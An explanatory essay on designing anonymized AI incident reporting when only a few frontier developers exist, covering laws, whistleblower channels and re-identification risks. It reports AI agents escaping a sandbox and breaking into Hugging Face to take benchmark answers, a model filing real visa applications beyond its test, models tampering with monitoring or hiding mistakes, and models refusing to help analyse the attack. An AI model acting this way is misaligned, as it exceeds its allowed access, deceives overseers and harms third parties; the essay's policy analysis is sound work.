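# Anonymizing AI incident reports when there are only a few frontier developers

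## What AI incident reports contain, who receives them, and why names are removed

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have, and is sent to a body outside the organization involved. A clearinghouse collects such reports from many sources, analyzes them and shares the lessons. Aviation, health care and nuclear power all have reporting systems, and a growing number of governments and researchers want them for AI. Proposals for AI clearinghouses often promise to remove names from the reports so that companies and their employees will describe failures candidly. That promise is hard to keep because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and the details of a failure can reveal which one was involved.

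### Incidents and near misses

Incidents are usually defined in terms of harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They noted that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, though theirs is consistent with broader safety research.

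An episode from 2026 shows how much depends on the way an incident is defined. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Under a harm-based definition, this looks like a near miss.

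Three US agencies have since defined incidents and near misses differently. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the human oversight its operator imposed, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a full control incident. Two clearinghouses could therefore file the same account under different headings, and anyone comparing their totals would need to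 know which definition each one used.

### What a useful report holds

*California SB 53* (2025), the first state law on frontier AI, requires the reporting form to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested that minimum against a real case. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Its researchers had been measuring the models' hacking ability with the usual safety classifiers switched off and the models confined to a sandbox, an isolated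 environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to take the test answers.

A date and a summary would have left out most of what other developers needed to know. Arnold and Llerena's list of open questions, together with the record-keeping that the federal guidance asks for, gives a fair outline of a full report:

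- the model, including whether the public can use it and which safeguards were off;
- the dates on which the event began, the developer noticed it, and the affected parties heard about it;
- the sequence of events, starting with the task, the prompts and the incentives the model had;
- tamper-resistant logs, from which an investigator can reconstruct what the agent did;
- the cause, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether earlier incidents had given warning;
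- the remedy, meaning how the developer stopped the activity and what it will change before testing resumes.

AI incident reports have no standard format yet. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) still listed collecting evidence and sharing incident information as future work.

### Where anonymity fits in the design

Whether to withhold names is one of several choices that a clearinghouse's designers have to make together. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and sorted them along seven dimensions:

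| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | learning from failures, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives | users, victims, outside parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has materialized | hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | open, confidential or anonymous |
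| What follows a report | information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The dimensions constrain one another, and the policy goal constrains the others most. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. People will not report to a voluntary channel meant for learning if they think a fine will follow. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each goal.

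"Anonymous" is also a loose word in this debate. People use it for four arrangements that protect a source to very different degrees.

Strictly speaking, a report is anonymous only if even the body that receives it does not know the source. An example is a contractor's description of a failed test, sent through a web form that has no name field and keeps no record of the sender. In a confidential report, the receiving body knows the source but withholds it from others. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs its portal this way, and its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites both developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. Information is de-identified when someone removes or alters the details that show whom it concerns, for instance by changing "OpenAI" to "a developer" and "Hugging Face" to "a software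 platform". Aggregated information replaces individual reports with totals or summaries, such as "four agents left their test environments this quarter".

One account can take several of these forms. A company might file it confidentially, the clearinghouse might circulate a de-identified version to other developers, and the public might see only a number in a table, which is roughly what California plans for its annual report. A promise of "anonymity" is therefore unclear unless the clearinghouse specifies which version each reader will get.

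### How many frontier developers there are

Removing a company's name from a report protects it more when the report could plausibly be about many other companies. Statisticians and privacy researchers call the group of possible companies the anonymity set. For incidents at frontier developers, this set is small, though people differ on its exact size.

California defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. Both must report incidents. The law does not list the companies it covers, and it directs the state's Department of Technology to consider how easily outsiders can verify whether a company qualifies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer,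 Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, still treated the choice of companies as an open design question in November 2026.

A voluntary accord between the White House and the AI industry gives a firmer number. The administration announced it on 29 September 2026, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) names six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) calls them "six frontier AI developers", although Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. The list leaves out developers in China and Europe, but six is still a reasonable working figure for the American frontier.

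For some kinds of incident, fewer developers are plausible subjects. The cases of escaped or intruding agents that Fischer and Presta reviewed at the end of November 2026 involved models from only three developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing or noticing them, but a reader trying to guess which developer an anonymized report describes would start with those three.

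### Who must report, and by when

At the end of 2026, there are few binding duties to report AI incidents, and their thresholds are high. No federal statute generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, although ordinary securities and data-breach rules can apply (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Three bills on frontier AI were circulating in Congress in early December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but none had become law. The states, the European Union and the White House have each set their own terms.

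| Source of the duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | an appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from early 2027) | essentially California's definition | 72 hours | state authorities |
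| Illinois, SB 315 (from early 2027) | essentially California's definition | 72 hours | state authorities |
| EU, AI Act | "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "without undue delay" | the EU's AI Office |
| White House demand, 9 October 2026 | any incident involving a company's models | "immediately" | federal officials, through a process still in design in October |

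The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in September, issued the demand after Anthropic reported the visa applications and other episodes. The demand covers all AI companies, and the task force called it "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear.

California's definition, which the other two states share, covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: death or bodily injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or bodily injury after a loss of control, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The other, which requires no injury, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed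 to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Very few incidents meet that threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials concluded the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly done so. OpenAI did notify the EU about the break-in. The AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report at all.

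So for now, the reports most useful for learning, including those of near misses, will mostly be voluntary. Near misses will probably also make up most of what there is to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The proportions in AI could be quite different, but a clearinghouse that receives only reports of disasters will receive few reports.

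### Why reporters want protection

A candid incident report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use that record to try to establish what the company knew. The company's legal exposure is hard to estimate because the law on hacking by AI agents is unsettled. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether existing computer-crime law, consumer-protection rules or new statutes should apply.

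Companies also worry about their reputation. On the day Anthropic told the task force about its models' use of government systems, the task force published a statement calling that use "unauthorized and fraudulent". Arnold and Llerena see a general pattern here, in which companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. Competitors may also learn from a detailed account of how a model was trained or tested. Individual reporters, such as employees or outside testers, mainly fear retaliation.

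There is decent evidence that such fears suppress reporting. Wei and Heim's review of earlier studies found that a primary reason individuals do not report is fear of being identified and of the reprisals or loss of reputation that might follow. A lack of confidentiality may also skew which incidents people report. Both individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In a survey of health-care providers published in 2005, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law shielded those reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other side's documents.

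This evidence comes from other fields and applies only partly to AI developers. The physicians were predicting their own behavior, which is weaker evidence than a change in the number of reports. They were also individuals, whereas the reporter in AI will often be a company with lawyers and shareholders. Wei and Heim found little research on anonymity for companies that must report. The physicians were also responding to an offer of legal protection rather than the removal of their names, and the same review found that fear of identification persists even in fully anonymous systems.

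Developers' conduct so far is mixed evidence on whether they need anonymity to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal. They also report that Google took nearly two months to acknowledge publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Fear would explain the delays, but so would slow investigation, which is the reason OpenAI gave when it apologized. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of their agents' break-ins under their own names.

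Officials still seem to take the deterrent seriously. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the task force advised agencies in November to limit companies' liability for 12 months because the prospect of regulatory action discourages companies from sharing information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters, instead describes talks about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Neither account makes clear how far any liability relief would extend to AI developers.

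Removing names seems easier than changing the law, but it may not be enough when there are only about six developers, though it might be in an industry with hundreds of similar companies. If OpenAI's name were removed from the Hugging Face account, a reader would still see that an unreleased model was tested alongside a released one on a hacking benchmark, escaped through an unknown software flaw, and broke into a platform that had already announced the attack and its date. Those details may reveal whose model it was, but they are also much of what another developer would want to know before running a similar test.

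## Deciding whose identity to protect, and from whom

An incident report can identify the company whose model failed, the person who filed the report, the organization that the model harmed, and any user whose conversations appear in the record. Deleting details to hide the company from its rivals may still leave an employee identifiable to the company. So before a clearinghouse removes anything, its staff have to decide whom they are protecting and from whom.

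### Parties and readers

A company that reports an incident mostly wants to hide its identity from outsiders, while an employee who reports one is afraid of being identified by the company. An organization that was attacked may not want its customers to hear that an AI agent got past its defenses, and it has good reason to keep the method from other attackers. Users often won't know that a report exists, and protecting their identities takes separate work on the stored conversations.

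How much a reader can work out depends on what that reader already knows.

| Reader | Already knows | Could identify | Needs from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | earlier filings, and whatever it can order a company to hand over | any of the four parties | the company's name, the evidence and a contact |
| Rival developer | common tests and tools, and industry gossip | the company | how the failure happened and what fixed it |
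| Employer | staff lists, access records, meeting notes | the employee who reported | the problem, without the reporter's name |
| Journalist | public announcements, court papers, inside sources | the company, the victim, sometimes the reporter | enough detail to check the story |
| Plaintiff | its own losses, and later any documents a court orders the company to produce | the company | the company's name and what it knew |
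| Attacker | known software flaws, and who runs the affected software | the victim | nothing |

A regulator usually needs the company's name. Without it, officials can't ask follow-up questions, check that the fix worked, or notice that three reports describe the same model. A rival needs only the lesson, such as which kind of sandbox failed and how the model got out. An employer can recognize an employee from facts that mean nothing to the public, like the hour of a meeting or a phrase from an internal log.

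Protecting one party's identity can also depend on hiding another's. A recognizable victim can lead readers to the developer, as in the Hugging Face case. Victims can also name the developer themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI was reviewing its agents' recent activity and notifying the organizations whose systems they had affected, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Each organization could probably recognize its own incident in a de-identified report, and a clearinghouse has no obvious way to stop it from naming OpenAI.

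### An employee's report, as the employer reads it

Suppose someone at a developer with 3,000 staff reports that a model tampered with its own monitoring during a test, and the clearinghouse withholds the reporter's name. A member of the public who knew the company would still have 3,000 candidates, but the employer could narrow the list by comparing each detail in the report with its own records.

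| What the report gives away | Employees who fit | Cost of cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter works at the company | 3,000 | |
| The reporter worked on the test | 40 | readers lose the setting in which the model failed |
| The reporter saw the log | 6 | readers lose the best evidence for the account |
| The reporter objected in a meeting | 2 | readers lose the fact that managers had a warning |

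The anonymity set, here the employees who could have written the report, has shrunk from 3,000 to 2, although no one has published a name.

The last step is partly a guess. If the report mentions the objection without saying who made it, the author could be one of the four people who saw the log and didn't object. But an employer doesn't need proof to leave both objectors off the next project, so one of them may be punished for a report someone else wrote. Cutting the meeting from the report would help less than it appears to in the table, since managers tend to remember who objected.

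Clearinghouse staff can't do this editing well on their own, because they don't know that only six people opened the log. The reporter may know, or can make a decent guess, so it makes sense to show the reporter the edited version first. The clearinghouse can do that only if it has a way to contact the reporter.

Fewer internal records can identify outside testers and users, but more recipients may see their reports. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, an open-source system for sending one report to every developer, security body and incident database that a flaw concerns. As of July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and each extra answer that helps an engineer may also help someone identify the sender. Zhu and her colleagues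 compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that their policies on anonymity and disclosure varied widely. A tester who sends the same report to ten recipients therefore relies on even the least careful one to protect the tester's identity.

### What the proposals promise, and to whom

Early proposals for sharing AI incidents mainly aimed to protect companies. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) noted that a company that shares an incident faces harms such as bad publicity, while the benefits spread across the field. They suggested that a neutral third party sign a non-disclosure agreement with each company, collect its private information and anonymize it. A separate organization could run the database. Incidents could be kept private or made public, with or without names.

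A year later, in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) called this a collective action problem. A company has little reason to disclose its failures if it can't trust competitors to disclose theirs. They thought "anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party" could encourage sharing until regulators required it.

In both versions the third party anonymizes the reports, so it would normally know the source, and the reports would be confidential rather than strictly anonymous. Neither incident-sharing scheme gives employees a way to report something the company would rather not disclose, although Avin and colleagues separately ask developers for clear policies against retaliation.

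*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides the recipients of reports into three groups: government bodies, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. All three receive information about incidents, near misses and safeguards, but only government receives details of how a company builds, trains and deploys its models. An incident report sent to a rival would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Developers receive information only if they also contribute it, which gives companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding.

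In this framework, de-identification is meant only to protect a developer's reputation. Kolt and colleagues think it probably suits reports to other developers and experts better than reports to government. They would give the named version to government bodies that are independent, technically competent, able to act and able to keep information secure. That division seems right to me, but a body could meet all four conditions and still use the report to bring a case. They suggest legal safe harbors to address that problem.

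They also concede that removing the name may fail, for instance when readers can infer the developer from the evaluations described. Their appendix on biosecurity suggests how easily this could happen. It says other developers and experts should receive details such as evaluation methods, the size of the testing team and how the model was fine-tuned, and people at rival labs are the readers most likely to recognize them. Each rival can also rule itself out as the source. Before it circulates a report, a clearinghouse can estimate how likely readers are to identify the developer from such clues.

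*Message Incoming*, by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), proposes a voluntary national system called the AI Incident Reporting Hub. They wrote it for the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy nonprofit, and Robusto made much the same case in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Developers could file reports, and so could researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI. Any of them could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their reports with other contributors would keep their access to the hub's data, and those who refused would lose their early or fuller access.

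Both memos propose housing the hub at NIST, partly because NIST sets standards and doesn't enforce rules. Yet Croxton and colleagues also expect that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which do. They want steps to minimize retribution against organizations that come forward voluntarily, and they contrast this with whistleblower cases. The distinction is reasonable, since a company reported by its own employee hasn't volunteered anything. But the hub's staff would need to record who filed each report, because they would promise different protections for the same incident depending on whether the company or someone inside it reported it. Both memos also recommend legal protection against retaliation for employees, in addition to confidentiality.

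### California's channel for employees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the frontier AI law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, it is unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one.

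Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and share disclosures and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee accuses.

This process may not keep reporters anonymous. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* predicts that companies will probably be able to work out who filed a report, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees. The law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying to identify the reporter. In the example above, restricting the channel to the 40 people on the test would limit the anonymity set to 40 before anyone read the report.

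It is also unclear who qualifies as a "covered employee". Depending on how broadly the term is read, it could include a substantial share of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that contractors and outside evaluators fall outside the protections, though employees who aren't "covered" can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law when they report a legal violation.

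The legal remedies are uneven. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but the retaliation rule requires "reasonable cause". Someone who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause would have no claim under that rule if the company unmasked and punished them. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because once an employee shows that unlawful retaliation contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

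An employee who reports to the Attorney General avoids the employer's own channel, but the Institute for Law & AI found no requirement that this route be anonymous or confidential. The law exempts employee reports from public-records requests, so journalists can't get them that way. The Attorney General can still send the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that omits the employee's confidentiality.

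It does appear in the rules for the Attorney General's annual report. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the Governor anonymized, aggregated information about the employee reports it has reviewed, and leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. This report is separate from the Office of Emergency Services' annual report on critical safety incidents. Very few employers may be involved. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers under the law, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. More may qualify now.

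The Attorney General is also a litigant. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). An OpenAI employee might take the lawsuit as a sign that the office acts on the information it receives, but might also worry that a confidential account could become evidence, which OpenAI's lawyers would want to examine.

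### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees may fear dismissal. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

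The three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. NPR reported that Korbak wrote that the company blamed how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had received that access for work and had tried to get the IT department to remove it.

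OpenAI rejects this account. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also denied firing employees for raising concerns in an internal memo that it gave to NPR. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

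The case is relevant to whether employees will report at all, but it isn't evidence that companies unmask anonymous employees, because OpenAI knew who its contact with METR was. The three wrote in a joint letter that talk about their dismissals was making current staff "afraid to speak", and a colleague could feel that fear without knowing which side was telling the truth. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Such editing may protect a company's secrets, but it does little to protect the person who sends the material. SB 53's list of people to whom a covered employee can safely report a concern also leaves out outside evaluators such as METR.

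### Anonymous or confidential filing

A clearinghouse that never learns a reporter's name can't leak it, forward it to another agency or give it to a court. This makes fully anonymous filing attractive when the receiver is also suing the employer, or when no law requires the receiver to keep names secret. Anonymous filing offers much less protection against an employer who reads the report. In the example of the 3,000 staff, the employer narrowed the possible reporters to two from the contents alone.

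Anonymous filing also makes the report harder to use. Staff can't ask the reporter what came next in the log, and they may be unable to confirm that the reporter ever worked at the company. Three similar reports could come from three witnesses, one persistent person, or even a rival. A way to reply to the reporter solves part of this. The internal process California requires must include monthly updates to people who may be anonymous, so it needs something like a numbered mailbox that the reporter can check. An outside clearinghouse could ask questions through a similar mailbox, though it would get answers only if the reporter came back.

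With confidential filing, the receiver's staff can verify the reporter's job, ask for documents and check which details would give the reporter away. This works only if reporters trust the receiver, and a privacy statement on a web form gives them little reason to. They need to know which other agencies can see the file, whether the receiver can resist a subpoena, and what happens if someone breaches confidentiality.

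Confidential filing is usually better for companies. There are so few frontier developers that a competent receiver might guess the source of an anonymous report anyway, and a company's report is of limited use if nobody can question its engineers. The decision is harder for employees. A clearinghouse could reasonably let them file either confidentially or anonymously, with a way to contact those who withhold their names. It should tell all of them before they file that their employer may recognize the story.

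## Testing whether a report without names still identifies the developer

After clearinghouse staff decide to hide a developer's identity, they need to check whether deleting the name is enough. They can examine the remaining clues themselves, and they can ask informed people to guess the developer. Examining the clues is worth doing first because it sometimes shows that no amount of editing will hide the developer's identity.

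### Counting the developers who fit

Privacy researchers measure this kind of protection with k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998 for tables of personal data such as medical records. A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same indirect identifiers (such as age, sex and postcode) as at least k − 1 other rows. Someone who knows those facts about a neighbor then can't narrow the search to fewer than k rows. The equivalent rule for incident reports is that every published record must fit at least k developers.

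The number k can't exceed the number of developers. If only four companies train frontier models, no report can satisfy a rule that requires five possible developers, even if the clearinghouse cuts it down to "an AI incident occurred". A rival developer can also rule itself out, which leaves three candidates. If two rivals share what they know, two candidates remain, and if all three do, they can identify the developer.

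Staff should count companies rather than reports. Suppose a clearinghouse publishes five reports of models that disabled their own monitoring during tests lasting several days. A rule that counted reports would pass them at k = 5, even if only one developer ran such long tests and everyone in the field knew it.

A record can also meet the rule and still harm the developers. If a clearinghouse with four contributing developers announces that all four found models hiding mistakes from their supervisors, readers learn that each company had the problem, even though they can't match any one account to a company. If the figure is three out of four, each company looks 75% likely to have had the problem, including the one that didn't.

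### Weighing the clues

k-anonymity has another weakness, which is that it treats every possible developer as equally likely. Readers don't. A reader who can't exclude anyone may still be fairly sure of the answer, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how sure.

Take five developers, A to E, each of which starts at 20%. The draft report contains two clues. One concerns capability: the model passed a very hard hacking test. Staff estimate that a report about A or B would contain this clue with probability 0.9, and a report about C, D or E with probability 0.2, since those three rarely have models that good. To update, a reader multiplies each developer's starting probability by the probability of the clue:

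- A and B: 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 each
- C, D and E: 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 each

The results add up to 0.48. Dividing each by that total makes the probabilities sum to 100% again, so A's probability is 0.18 / 0.48 = 37.5%.

The other clue is that the incident happened in the week before a model release. This clue has probability 0.8 if the developer is A, which released a model at about the right time, and 0.1 if it is any of the others. Multiplying these by each developer's probability before this clue gives 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.300 for A, 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.0375 for B, and about 0.008 for each of the other three. The total is 0.3625, so the probability that the developer is A is 0.300 / 0.3625, or about 83%.

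| Developer | Before reading | After the capability clue | After both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 37.5% | 82.8% |
| B | 20% | 37.5% | 10.3% |
| C, D and E, each | 20% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

The report could still be about any of the five developers, so it passes a rule of k = 5 while strongly suggesting A. For a reader who works at B and knows the report isn't about B, the probability that it is about A starts at 25%, rises to 60% with the capability clue and reaches 92% with both clues.

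An editor can also use these probabilities to choose what to cut. Removing the timing clue lowers the probability that A is the developer back to 37.5%, while removing the capability clue lowers it only to 67%. The editor should cut the date first here, especially since other developers probably have more use for the capability.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that for any given developer, a report containing one clue is no more or less likely to contain the other. Real clues are often dependent. If all developers run their hardest tests just before a release, a report of a very hard test will often carry a pre-release date, whichever developer filed it. Suppose that, among reports with the capability clue, the timing clue has probability 0.8 for A and 0.4 for each of the others. The probability that A filed the report is then 55% instead of 83%.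 If the timing clue added no information beyond the capability clue, the probability would stay at 37.5%. Dependence can also make a pair of clues more revealing. For example, B might often run very hard tests and often have incidents before releases, but never both together, so a report with both clues would rule out B.

So the editor should estimate, for each developer, how likely each detail would be if that developer were the source, given everything else in the draft. These estimates will be rough, and so is the assumption that all developers are equally likely to be the source. A developer that runs more tests, or is more willing to report, is more likely to be the source before anyone reads the report. If A files half of all reports and the other four split the rest evenly, the same two independent clues raise the probability that A is the source to 95%.

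### Clues that remain after the name is gone

Kolt and colleagues' warning that readers may infer a developer from its evaluations applies to several other kinds of detail.

| Clue | What a reader can compare it with | Vaguer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Date near a release | launch announcements, or a victim's own disclosure | the quarter or half-year |
| Capability level | published test scores | "a highly capable model" |
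| Product feature | product pages and manuals | "a coding agent" |
| Named evaluation | papers that list which companies ran it | "a test of hacking ability" |
| Partner | press releases and the partner's own reports | "an outside tester" |
| Quoted model output | text from public models | a description in the editor's words |

A benchmark's name and a model's score on it can help identify the developer in an incident report. The benchmark in the Hugging Face case, ExploitGym, measures how many of 898 known software flaws a model can turn into working attacks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given the benchmark's designers feedback and helped run it on their models. In the results published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5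 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15.

If a nameless report mentioned ExploitGym, a reader would therefore probably start with three companies. If it added that the model had solved more than 100 tasks, the reader could use the published results to narrow the list to two. Neither step is certain, because other developers could run the benchmark too, and scores go out of date within months as new models appear. But if the report said only "a test of hacking ability", another developer wouldn't know to check its own ExploitGym runs, which may be the most useful thing it could learn from the report.

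Mentioning a developer's partners can be even more revealing. In late July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, were assessing its models' behavior in the incident. After that, the sentence "two outside research groups reviewed the logs" would have pointed many readers in the field to OpenAI, though it would have revealed little a month earlier.

### Recognizing a model by its writing

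Quoted output can be a clue to the developer even if the editor notices nothing distinctive about it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognize which model had written each response. With ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek as the five candidates, the classifier was right about 97% of the time on responses it hadn't seen in training, compared with 20% for random guessing.

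Much of the signal comes from word choice. When the researchers shuffled the words of each response into random order, the classifier's accuracy hardly fell. It also did better than chance from only the first few tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce one at a time. An editor who trims or rearranges a quotation may therefore leave the most recognizable part in place.

Paraphrasing doesn't reliably hide the source either. Sun and colleagues found that the patterns persisted after another language model had rewritten, translated or summarized the text. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites authorship studies which found that stylistic features could still identify the source model after paraphrase or translation.

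These results probably overstate the risk for a typical incident report. The classifier had labeled examples from every candidate and had to choose from a fixed list. An outsider can collect plenty of text from a public model but none from an unreleased one, although it may write like related models that are public. The experiment also used ordinary responses to prompts, whereas the record of an agent's actions may consist mostly of commands. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from its attacker and still didn't know which model had produced them.

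In most reports, the writer can paraphrase the model's output instead of quoting it. Paraphrasing is harder when the exact wording is the evidence, such as when the model wrote in its notes that it was breaking a rule. A short quote may be enough in these cases, and a classifier is less likely to identify the developer from a few words than from a page.

### The Hugging Face intrusion before OpenAI came forward

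For five days in July 2026, the public knew many details of the attack on Hugging Face but not which developer's models had carried it out. Those five days are the closest thing to a natural test of whether readers can identify a developer from the details of an incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a weekend intrusion by an autonomous agent that took many thousands of actions. The agent seemed to run on software built for security research. Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model powered the agent. It considered whether someone had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules or had used a freely downloadable model that had none, but neither explanation was right.

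The press hadn't identified the developer by 20 July either. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that the company still couldn't identify the model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believed his staff had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop", so he was still assuming that a person had started it. Much of the discussion Forlini described was about American models refusing to help Hugging Face analyze the attack and a Chinese model doing the work instead. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* likewise reported that Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward on 21 July. None of these accounts names a suspected developer. Someone may have guessed correctly in private, but there was no public consensus before OpenAI came forward.

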